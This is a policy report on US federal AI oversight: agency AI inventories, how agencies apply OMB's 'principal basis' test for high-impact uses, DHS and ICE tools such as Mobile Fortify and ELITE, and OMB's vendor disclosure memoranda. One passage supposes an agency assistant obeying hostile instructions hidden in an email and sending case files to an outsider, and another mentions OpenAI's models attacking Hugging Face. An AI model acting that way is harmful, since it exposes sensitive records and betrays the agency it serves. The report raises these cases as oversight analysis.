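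The 2024 number was unusually low. NASA was one of the two agencies with the most AI uses in fiscal 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Officials from NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because OMB's instructions had clarified what counted as research and development. Energy's total rose from 79 to 340 in 2025. The rules on research probably explain some of that increase, though Energy may also have started many new projects.

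Removing these two agencies gives a rough idea of how much they matter:

| Agencies included | Uses in 2024 | Uses in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, using the incomplete 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| All, using the complete 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| All except NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |
| All except NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 39.8% |

The last figure is too low if much of Energy's growth was real. It could also be too high, because other agencies may have found and reported uses they already had. Nine agencies reported for the first time in 2025, according to Brookings, and some of them had presumably used AI before. Government use of AI clearly grew, but nobody can calculate a reliable growth rate from these totals.

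### How accurate the entries are

Agencies write their own entries, and OMB checks whether they fit the required fields. Most of what outsiders know about the inventories' accuracy comes from auditors.

In 2023, GAO examined the inventories of 20 large civilian agencies. Only five had given complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as leaving out a use's stage of development, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

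GAO found a similar error at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The department's inventory listed two AI tools for cybersecurity, but officials told the auditors that one of them was not AI. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate. More importantly, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that DHS reviewed entries before publication without checking whether they described AI. In October 2024, the department made a manager in each component agency responsible for accuracy and told these managers to consult technical staff. GAO then closed its recommendation.

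Agencies also differ in what they choose to list. According to Brookings, some included statistical programming languages such as R and Stata, occasionally more than once, while others did not. A larger inventory may therefore reflect greater use of AI or just more thorough reporting.

Omissions are a bigger problem for oversight than surplus entries, and they are harder to detect. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory for 2021 to 2024. Officials told GAO they had believed they had nothing to report for the first three of those years, but the agency had been using machine learning to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. Nobody had asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. By 2024, SBA had an internal list of 21 uses and had promised on its website to publish an inventory, but it never did. When the auditors asked why, the staff responsible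 had left and nobody had documented the decision.

SBA finally published its first inventory in March 2026, with seven entries. That September, its inspector general found that the inventory had left out a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) connects the pilot to a $300,000 deal that SBA signed with Palantir in January, listed in contracting documents as "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". Anyone who searched the contract records could have learned about the project despite its omission from the inventory.

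SBA published its inventory two months after signing the deal, and OMB's instructions cover pilots and encourage agencies to keep their public lists current, though SBA could argue that it signed after the December deadline for submissions. It has agreed to set up a process for collecting AI uses from across the agency. Others could check inventories with little effort by comparing each one with the agency's recent contracts for AI products. This would work better if the inventories still included contract numbers.

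Brookings notes that the inventories also do not account for AI that agencies deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The administration launched this unit in early 2025 to cut spending and staff, and said it would use modern technology to do so. OMB does not name the unit in its list of exclusions. This gap matters because DOGE's work concerned federal jobs and spending, where mistakes by an AI system could affect many people.

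Even accurate entries can be hard to follow over time. Each use should have a unique identifier that stays the same when an agency rewrites the name or description. HHS, Education, State and GSA, among others, left identifiers out of their public 2025 inventories, as OMB allows, and OMB had removed them from its combined files for 2023 and 2024. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name instead, and paired just over 1,000 of the 2,133 uses from 2024 with one from 2025. The rest may have ended or been renamed.

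Many fields are blank. The topics that AI Analytics lists cover 2,865 entries, so as many as 746, about a fifth, may have no topic. Blanks are most common in the answers about safeguards for high-impact uses. AI Analytics records these as "not stated", because an agency that left a field empty may still have the safeguard in place. GAO judged the 2023 and 2024 data reliable enough for a general overview of the number and types of uses agencies reported, and the 2025 data can be trusted about as far.

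### The British alternative

The United Kingdom asks for more detail about fewer systems. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies mainly to tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public, so it would usually not cover an internal writing assistant. The template has fields for each model's name and version, the supplier, the procurement procedure, the model's performance and the risks the department identified. A completed British record could therefore include several details about a frontier model that a complete US entry would not.

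The British government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but the departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments and other public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025.

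## How agencies decide which AI uses are high-impact

Agencies must answer detailed inventory questions about safeguards only for the AI uses they label high-impact. The label also determines whether an agency must test and monitor the AI and offer people an appeal. Each agency applies the label itself, so its decisions depend heavily on how it reads a single phrase in an OMB memorandum.

### The definition and the presumption

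The phrase is "a principal basis", and it comes from M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A use is high-impact if it meets two conditions. The AI's output must serve as a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of these:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization
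- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

OMB's wording is "a principal basis", so an output can qualify even when the official also relies on other evidence. Some readers, including Brookings, write "the principal basis", which would be a stricter test. OMB adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

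To make the label easier to apply, OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, screening job applicants, detecting fraud in government services, moving robots that could injure someone, and running the safety-critical parts of infrastructure. The law enforcement category covers many uses, including identifying suspects, forecasting crime, matching faces, and monitoring social media.

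An agency can rebut the presumption by having an "appropriate agency official" notify its Chief AI Officer in writing that the use does not meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer can reverse that decision at any time. Agencies must give OMB these determinations on request and, as far as law and government policy allow, publish a summary of each one with its justification.

The rules do not cover AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards. DoD's other systems are not exempt, but DoD publishes no inventory where outsiders could look for the results.

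### Safeguards, waivers and the April deadline

For a high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment under conditions that reflect expected real-world results.
2. Complete an impact assessment and update it periodically.
3. Monitor the AI for poor performance and harm to rights, privacy or security.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
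6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that buys a frontier model usually cannot inspect it. OMB therefore lets agencies test a model by querying the service and observing the answers, or by sending test data to the vendor and getting the results back. The impact assessment covers the AI's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), OMB dropped the 2024 rules' explicit requirement to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups.

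A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver.

A pilot is exempt from the required practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it. The agency should still follow the practices where feasible and let people opt in or out when possible.

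OMB issued the memorandum on April 3, 2025 and gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following the practices for each high-impact use, or to "safely discontinue" the AI. Agencies had to be ready to show OMB this documentation but did not have to publish it by that date.

### Two tests applied to a tip line

The "principal basis" test predates the Trump administration. OMB's 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, already used the phrase to define the AI uses it covered, which it called rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes the phrase in its summary of the rights-impacting definition. The memorandum also had a broader test, whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which determined when a use was presumed to be covered, as a legal commentary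 on Mondaq explains. If an AI tool significantly influenced a listed type of decision, it was covered unless the agency showed that it was not a principal basis for the decision. The Trump administration's change was therefore subtler than replacing the broader test with "principal basis", as people often describe it.

Suppose a law enforcement agency receives 1,000 tips a day. A language model ranks them by urgency, and an investigator reads the top 100 and decides which to pursue. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, has a similar system. It uses a Palantir tool with commercially available language models to review and categorize incoming tips, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

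The ranking influences who comes under investigation, because the investigator never reaches most of the tips. If the ranking fell within one of the listed law enforcement purposes, the 2024 presumption would have applied. Only the agency's Chief AI Officer could have decided to rebut it, and would have had to document a risk assessment and report to OMB within 30 days.

The 2025 rules make the label easier to avoid. OMB moved "principal basis" into the sentence that introduces the list of presumed uses. Under a literal reading, an official who thinks the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision can conclude that the presumption never applied, which would leave nothing to rebut or publish. Agencies do not always read it this way. DHS lists dozens of uses as presumed high-impact and then rebuts the presumption. But even when an agency rebuts the presumption, the Chief AI Officer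 no longer has to make that decision.

Whether the ranking is a principal basis depends on the tip. For the 100 tips that the investigator reads, the agency can reasonably argue that the decision rests mainly on the tip's content and the investigator's judgement. The ranking is the only basis for ignoring the other 900, even if one of them describes a planned shooting. OMB recognizes elsewhere in the memorandum that risk can arise when AI "silently declines to take an action", but it did not include this in the definition.

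Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because these systems usually inform a person who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover the tip line, but also many trivial uses unless OMB still required a significant effect.

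### How agencies used the label in 2025

Agencies labelled 445 AI uses high-impact in 2025, or 12.3% of the total, according to Brookings. In 2024 they labelled 351 uses, or 16.5%, rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most high-impact uses, followed by Justice, DHS and Energy, according to FedScoop. The Department of Health and Human Services reported very few, although it has the largest inventory and a public health mission.

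Agencies classed another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but judged not to be. DHS is responsible for a large share of these. Tech Policy Press counted 55 high-impact uses and 49 rebutted ones in the department's inventory, which allows a comparison with the rest of government:

| | High-impact | Presumed high-impact, judged not | Judged not, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS | 55 | 49 | 47% |
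| All other agencies | 390 | 61 | 14% |
| Total | 445 | 110 | 20% |

The shares are only a rough guide, because some high-impact uses may fall outside the 15 categories and so never needed a rebuttal. Some of the difference is probably also because much of DHS's work involves law enforcement and biometrics.

Brookings also found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk label and eight that had gained one, among those it could match between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the 32 included machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. The 2024 definition contained the same phrase, so the downgrades probably resulted more from the easier rebuttal, or from a new reading of the phrase, than from a new definition.

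Agencies left out some required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the deployed uses they labeled high-impact. Some of these uses may still have had the safeguards. The figure is also a poor measure of compliance at the April deadline, because most agencies had first published their inventories months earlier. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their entries around the deadline, some by adding detail and others by removing the high-impact label.

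### Fraud flags and job applications

Small Business Administration (SBA) managers told the inspector general's staff that the loan-fraud pilot the agency had left out of its inventory was not high-impact. The inspector general thought it was, because the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent, according to FedScoop. OMB's list supports the inspector general, since it includes detecting the fraudulent use of government services. Even if the pilot had been exempt from the safeguards, it would still have needed certification from the Chief AI Officer.

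The inspector general also found that SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses at all. SBA agreed to create one.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the civil service, has encouraged agencies to apply the high-impact label less often. In August 2026 it advised them that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, review files before a job offer or analyse hiring metrics is generally not high-impact. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. OPM acknowledged that human oversight alone does not exempt a use from the label.

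OPM's argument is reasonable for an official who really does all this, but a personnel officer might have 400 applications, each with an AI summary and recommendation. The AI saves little time if the officer still reads every application in full, but if the officer reads only the summaries, the AI's output is much closer to being the basis for the decision. An agency could claim OPM's exemption in either case, and someone reading the inventory could not tell which one applied.

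Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a technology policy nonprofit, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the advice on evaluating applicants. He said a tool can have a big effect on an employment decision and still escape the safeguards. The high-impact label requires agencies to test, assess and monitor a tool, but it does not ban the tool, as OPM reminded agencies.

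### Homeland Security and Mobile Fortify

DHS's 2025 inventory, published on January 28, 2026, listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact. ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) agents had used this phone app since May 2025 to identify people in the field. An agent scans a face or fingerprints, and the app compares them with government records. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that those records hold more than 1.2 billion face images and that agents had also scanned American protesters.

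ICE correctly labeled the app high-impact, but after eight months of use it was still working on the impact assessment and had not identified the app's potential impacts. It also had not finished its monitoring protocols and had no fail-safe or appeal process. OMB's deadline was still two months away, so ICE did not yet have to stop using the app because of these gaps.

DHS defended Mobile Fortify to The Washington Post, saying the app was subject to "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data access, use and retention. An article from Vanderbilt Law School contrasts this with an internal DHS document obtained by 404 Media. According to the document, people cannot decline a scan and the department keeps the images for 15 years. In a coalition letter, the privacy group EPIC (2025) complained that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. In January 2026,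 Illinois and Chicago sued over the app's use.

The app's testing is also unclear. MeriTalk reported that DHS said ICE does not own the models behind Mobile Fortify and "did not train, test, or evaluate" them. CBP runs the matching systems and may have tested them. But according to Biometric Update, CBP describes them mainly as tools for border crossings, airports and trusted-traveller programmes. A good result at an airport, where the lighting is steady and the traveller faces the camera, would not show how well the system identifies someone on a street at night. OMB's testing rule is supposed to cover this difference by requiring tests that reflect real-world conditions.

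### The revised DHS inventory

DHS posted a revised inventory in mid-July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. EconoTimes dates the update itself to June 12. In the revised entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE answers the question about monitoring with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gives no results or error rate.

Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July with the high-impact uses that had lacked this information, which the public record does not show. ICE may have finished its safeguards by April 3 and published late, which OMB's rules would allow, or it may have kept using the app when it should have stopped.

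The revision changed other entries too. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions and found the following changes, among others:

| System | Change | Reason DHS gave |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | No longer high-impact; safeguard answers deleted | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database, used to screen visa applications | No longer high-impact | It works as an advanced search and is not a principal basis for any decision |
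| ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis | Moved back to a pilot; safeguard answers deleted | None |
| Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine, a screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None |
| ICE's Real-Time Language Translation Services | Listed as deployed since June 2025, having been listed as not yet deployed | None reported |
| ICE's Hurricane Score, which rated the risk that a person would abscond | Retired | None reported |
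| ICE's AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool | Retired | None reported |

The licence-plate tool had been operational since September 2025, according to DHS. The answers about its safeguards had all been "in-progress", so ICE removed little information by deleting them. But calling the tool a pilot could exempt ICE from the minimum practices without ICE showing that it had made the tool safer. The exemption requires ICE to keep the tool limited in scale and duration, and the inventory does not show whether it has.

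Tom Bowman, policy counsel at CDT, found the CBP downgrade more troubling because CBP had already filled in the safeguard answers and then removed them. He praised the translation entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. But the entry also showed that ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before the inventory disclosed it.

The résumé tool is one of the few high-impact entries that identify a frontier developer's model. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job candidates. ICE deployed it in January 2026, while testing and the impact assessment were still under way, and had retired it by the July update. Under OPM's advice from that August, an agency that deployed a similar tool might not report its safeguards at all.

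### ELITE and the department's use of "principal basis"

DHS used the "principal basis" test most controversially for a Palantir tool called ELITE, which uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants and rap sheets. The department judged that ELITE was not high-impact because "its outputs are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for significant decisions. EconoTimes reports that, according to DHS, officers review and validate ELITE's leads before deciding what to do.

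Other evidence suggests that ELITE plays a larger role. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites internal ICE materials, seen by 404 Media, which indicate that ELITE can map potential deportation targets, compile a dossier on each one and score how likely an address is to be current. It also cites sworn testimony from officers indicating that ICE uses the tool to find "target rich" areas. If officers choose a neighbourhood because ELITE shows many targets there, the map is a principal basis for going there, even if they check each address before knocking. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) rejects the department's broader argument that human review justifies its lower classifications.

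Assessments of the inventory as a whole have differed. GAO found in February 2026 that the January version contained the required information. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, published in October by Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, and co-author Stafford, argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's own minimal standards of transparency. According to EconoTimes, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford also think the public cannot assess the risks of specific systems from what DHS has published. Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions, since an answer can be complete without being informative. For example, "yes" fully answers whether ICE monitors Mobile Fortify for harm, but it does not help anyone judge whether the app works. An earlier audit by the DHS inspector general also found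 that the department had left 66 AI uses out of its public reporting without formal justification.

DHS has since given itself more room to depart from its own rules. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, its Chief AI Officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including bans on certain uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Bowman's objection that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the officer waives one of the seven practices. But Bowman noted that the officer can lift limits found only in the DHS directive without independent review, public notice or an end date.

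### Risks that do not depend on a decision

A frontier model can also cause serious harm without being the basis for any decision. For example, an agency might buy an office assistant to summarize documents and write code, and let it read an employee's email, search case files and run commands on the agency's network. The agency would probably not call the assistant high-impact, given those uses. But the assistant could delete records by mistake, or follow hostile instructions hidden in an email and send case files to an outsider. An employee could also use it to search for weaknesses in the network.

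OMB's definition could cover some of these risks, because it includes critical infrastructure and sensitive information as well as people's rights. An agency could label the assistant high-impact on those grounds. But it would have to make that judgment itself, since none of the 15 categories presumed to be high-impact is based on how capable a model is, how much it can access or whether it can act without approval.

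ICE's use of ELITE shows that access can itself be a problem. The agency gave new hires access to restricted information in the app before they had passed background checks, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). That risk would exist even if DHS were right that the app's addresses never determine whom ICE arrests. Agencies deal with access mainly through security authorization, which OMB treats as a separate process and which may not examine what an AI agent does with the access it has.

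The high-impact label also does little to catch changes in capability. Agencies must reassess a high-impact use after a significant modification, but they have no such duty for an ordinary assistant. A vendor can therefore replace the model behind that assistant with one that is much better at hacking, without the agency having to reconsider its classification. This will matter more as agencies give staff general access to models. ICE, for example, plans an assistant that would provide secure access to large language models (Wilkinson, 2026, *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*).

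Regulating AI by its use makes sense because the same model can draft a newsletter and score benefit claims, and an appeal process makes sense only for the claims. Applying all seven practices to every chatbot would also take staff away from the systems most likely to hurt someone. But OMB could add a second trigger for AI agents, based on which systems they can reach and what they can change without a person's approval. Agencies know what access they have granted, but they would often need the vendor to tell them what the model can do with it.

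## What agencies must ask of AI vendors, and what vendors tell them

An agency that buys a frontier model depends on the vendor for most of what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. OMB has issued three memoranda on what agencies should get from AI vendors. The first, M-24-18, encouraged agencies to ask about dangerous capabilities, but OMB withdrew it before it had much effect. The later two, M-25-22 and M-26-04, are mostly about cost, performance, data and political bias. None of the three is binding for national security systems.

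### The 2024 rules on testing generative AI

OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18), issued under the Biden administration in September 2024, included special rules for "general use enterprise-wide generative AI". These are widely applicable models that several of an agency's offices will share, and that the agency buys without being able to define every use in advance. The rules covered models bought from the GSA schedule or added to an existing cloud contract, so a department-wide ChatGPT or Claude licence would have qualified.

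Contracts for these models had to require vendors to document their testing before and after release, and what they did about any problems they found. Vendors also had to supply the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They had to give the agency enough detail to understand how the testers reached their conclusions and, where practicable, to reproduce the results. Vendors had to make the documentation public where feasible.

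Agencies could decide which risks the documentation had to cover. OMB encouraged them to include nine. The first was information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an official buying a writing assistant might have received evidence about whether the model could help someone build such a weapon. Another was problems in how people and AI systems interact, which, according to a footnote, can include deceptive behaviour by the AI. Agencies could also accept test results from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, as part of the documentation.

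M-24-18 set further terms for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. As far as practicable, contracts had to require vendors to have a process for reporting serious incidents to the agency within 72 hours, or in a timely manner depending on severity. Agencies also had to consider asking for the model's version, capabilities and safeguards. The version is missing from nearly all the public records described so far.

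The testing terms in M-24-18 applied to contracts whose solicitations came out at least 180 days after the memorandum, which meant March 23, 2025 or later. OMB rescinded the memorandum 11 days after that, on April 3, and its replacement, M-25-22, dropped the red-teaming documents, the list of risks and the incident reports. There is therefore no real track record to show whether vendors would have complied, or whether agencies would have understood what they received.

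### Data, lock-in and testing under M-25-22

M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to contract extensions after that date. GSA's $1 offers for ChatGPT and Claude came after OMB had withdrawn the old terms and before the new ones applied.

The strictest rule requires contracts to permanently prohibit the vendor from training its commercial models on an agency's non-public data, or on the outputs, unless the agency explicitly consents. The vendor can collect and keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. But training happens on the vendor's computers, so an agency would struggle to detect a violation.

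Contracts must also protect agencies against lock-in, where switching to another vendor becomes too expensive. The terms can cover prices, training for agency staff, the right to move data elsewhere, and rights to code and models produced under the contract. These terms also help with oversight, because a vendor has less reason to answer awkward questions from a customer that cannot leave. They offer less protection with a frontier model such as Claude, because an agency that switches to a competitor can take its documents and instructions but not the model.

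Before choosing a product, agencies must test the candidates as far as practicable. After the award, the contract must let them keep evaluating the system, for example every quarter. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use test data it has defined itself. The data should resemble the agency's real work, and the vendor should not have access to them, so that it cannot tune the model to the test. Agencies can let the vendor run the tests instead, but must monitor it closely and demand results detailed enough for someone else to check, if practicable.

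Suppose a benefits office keeps a private set of 500 questions from past claimants, with answers that its staff have verified. It can run them through the chat assistant every three months to see whether a new model makes more mistakes. But if the new model were also much better at breaking into computer networks, this test would not reveal it. OMB asks agencies to find out whether a system is "fit for purpose", which doesn't cover hacking ability because the office has no use for it.

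The rules on model changes are weaker because they are optional. In M-25-22, OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies should also consider requiring notice before a vendor adds AI features. An agency can therefore follow M-25-22 and still learn about a new model only when its staff start using it.

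The public has also lost some access. Under M-24-18, contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI could not stop an agency from disclosing its testing methods and results. Under M-25-22, contracts must not stop agencies from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests or what the tests find. The word "internally" lets an agency accept, without breaking OMB's rule, a vendor's term against publishing bad results. OMB also told GSA to build an online collection of contract language and negotiated prices, but only for executive branch agencies.

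When practicable, an agency must state in its solicitation whether it expects to use the AI in a high-impact way. Anyone can read this statement on SAM.gov, except for most schedule orders. A footnote defines high-impact AI as AI that serves as "the primary basis" for a decision, which is narrower than M-25-21's "a principal basis", so a purchasing official who relied on the footnote could miss some high-impact uses.

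### M-26-04 and "unbiased AI"

On December 11, 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It implements an order by President Trump against "woke AI" and sets two principles for large language models. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

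M-26-04 covers every language model an agency buys, whatever the agency plans to do with it. It applies to new orders as well as solicitations, so agencies that order from the GSA schedule cannot avoid it. It also covers models inside other software, whereas M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with some AI in them, such as a word processor that suggests text.

Agencies must ask the vendor for at least four things:

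- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarizes the training, known risks, safeguards and test scores
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

Frontier developers usually publish the first three, so an agency that asks for them may get little that a researcher could not download. The request matters more when the seller is a smaller company with a product built on someone else's model.

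The card is the most likely of these documents to contain evidence about dangerous capabilities. Frontier developers often use their cards to report whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons. But a vendor could omit those results and still satisfy OMB's memorandum.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The optional list includes the hidden instructions that steer a model's answers, the kinds of output its filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with the regulations of another government, such as a US state or a foreign country. The list also includes red-teaming, but as a way to find bias. OMB wants these requests to focus on the two principles, and tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. A footnote allows agencies to use the disclosures more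 broadly when comparing offers, if they state this in the solicitation. A cautious agency could therefore score vendors on the dangerous-capability tests in their system cards, though OMB's guidance doesn't suggest it.

M-26-04 is firmer about enforcement. Agencies should make the disclosure requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Where practicable, agencies should add the requirements to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) calls this scrutiny of existing contracts weak and objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

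DoD issued templates for applying M-26-04 on October 20, 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that they include wording for solicitations and contracts, and a form on which the office that needs the AI selects the disclosures it wants. DoD's components can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. GSA has issued its own AI contract clause, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives the clause's effective date as October 19.

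The following table compares the main requirements in the three memoranda.

| Requirement | Who receives the information | Must anyone publish it? | Does it concern dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test and red-teaming results (M-24-18, rescinded) | Agency | Yes, where feasible | Yes, if the agency follows OMB's suggested list |
| Reports of serious incidents (M-24-18, rescinded) | Agency | No | Only if a capability leads to an incident |
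| Tests and monitoring during the contract (M-25-22) | Agency, and the vendor if it runs the tests | No | Not specifically |
| Notice of new AI features (M-25-22, optional) | Agency | No | No |
| Acceptable use policy (M-26-04) | Agency | No, but developers usually do | It may forbid dangerous uses |
| Model, system or data card (M-26-04) | Agency | No, but frontier developers usually do | Often, but OMB does not require it |
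| Details of training, filters and bias tests (M-26-04, optional) | Agency | No | Only incidentally |
| Users' complaints about biased or untruthful answers (M-26-04) | Agency and vendor | No | No |

No current requirement obliges a vendor to tell an agency about an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. An agency would probably have learned of that attack from the news or from OpenAI's publications, unless its contract required more than OMB does.

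### What vendors wrote on a standard form

OMB's rules rely on vendors to give useful answers. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from state and local governments, which have sent vendors a standard set of questions for several years. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, created a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Vendors that want to join the coalition must fill one in. The coalition makes completed sheets available in a searchable registry.

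*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed sheets, some public and some with restricted access. Two researchers independently scored each sheet from 1 to 3 for how much it disclosed, using a scale from the nonprofit CDT, and settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

The vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. They said much less about how they had built and tested the products. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another ten got the middle score, typically because the vendor named the kind of data but not its source.

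Slightly more than half of the sheets also got the lowest score for evaluation (the paper gives both 21 and 22 as the count). Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. When vendors did give numbers, buyers often could not interpret them. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which could be impressive for questions about eligibility for disability benefits but not for ones about library opening hours. No vendor reported results on a public test set, so a city could not compare two products by their scores.

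Some vendors used the performance question to advertise. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. A buyer would also want to know how many of the reports contained errors.

Some vendors held back because they worried that competitors would get their answers through public records requests, and one said its methods were "our edge". Others could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and did not know what data that company had used. Many agency staff treated the sheet as a way to start a conversation. One official said a vendor had been more open because it trusted the agency not to use an imperfect answer against it.

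The study is limited as evidence about frontier AI because it covers 39 products sold to local governments, and its interviews were with vendors that had 200 employees or fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more about their testing than most of these vendors did. But federal agencies also buy frontier models inside other companies' products, and the study is more relevant to those purchases. OMB warns in M-26-04 that what an agency can learn through a reseller or integrator depends on whether the original developer cooperates.

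The scores also measure how much a vendor disclosed, and a detailed answer can still be wrong. The coalition mainly checks whether the sheets are complete, so it might not catch a false answer. The researchers worked closely with the coalition, which may have given them better access but also meant they were not complete outsiders.

### AI that arrives without a normal purchase

A form can help only if someone sends it to the vendor. Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees between December 2023 and June 2024 and found several ways that cities could acquire AI without a competitive solicitation or a negotiated contract. Employees could buy a cheap subscription with a government purchasing card or open a free account. Companies, foundations and universities could donate a tool. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". A city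 could also "piggyback" on a contract that another government had negotiated, often without adding its own terms.

The employees' managers did not always know about these tools. An IT leader in one city said that departments could make purchases below a set amount with little central oversight, and that his office might hear about them only afterwards. He recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have exposed residents' information. Another city centrally reviewed everything involving a vendor, including donations.

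Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI without a formal solicitation. They did not count purchases, and they found the seven cities they studied through professional contacts, which skewed the sample towards large ones. Their study is therefore better evidence that cities get AI this way than of how often they do. The federal rules probably have a similar gap, because OMB's requirements take effect through solicitations, orders and contracts. They would not reach a federal employee who opens a free chatbot account.

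Three of the cities responded by creating an AI review separate from the purchasing process. One built it into an online system that handled all its purchases, and an employee there was fairly confident of catching any AI that came through. In cities where departments could buy software on their own, the reviewers still depended on someone telling them about the purchase.

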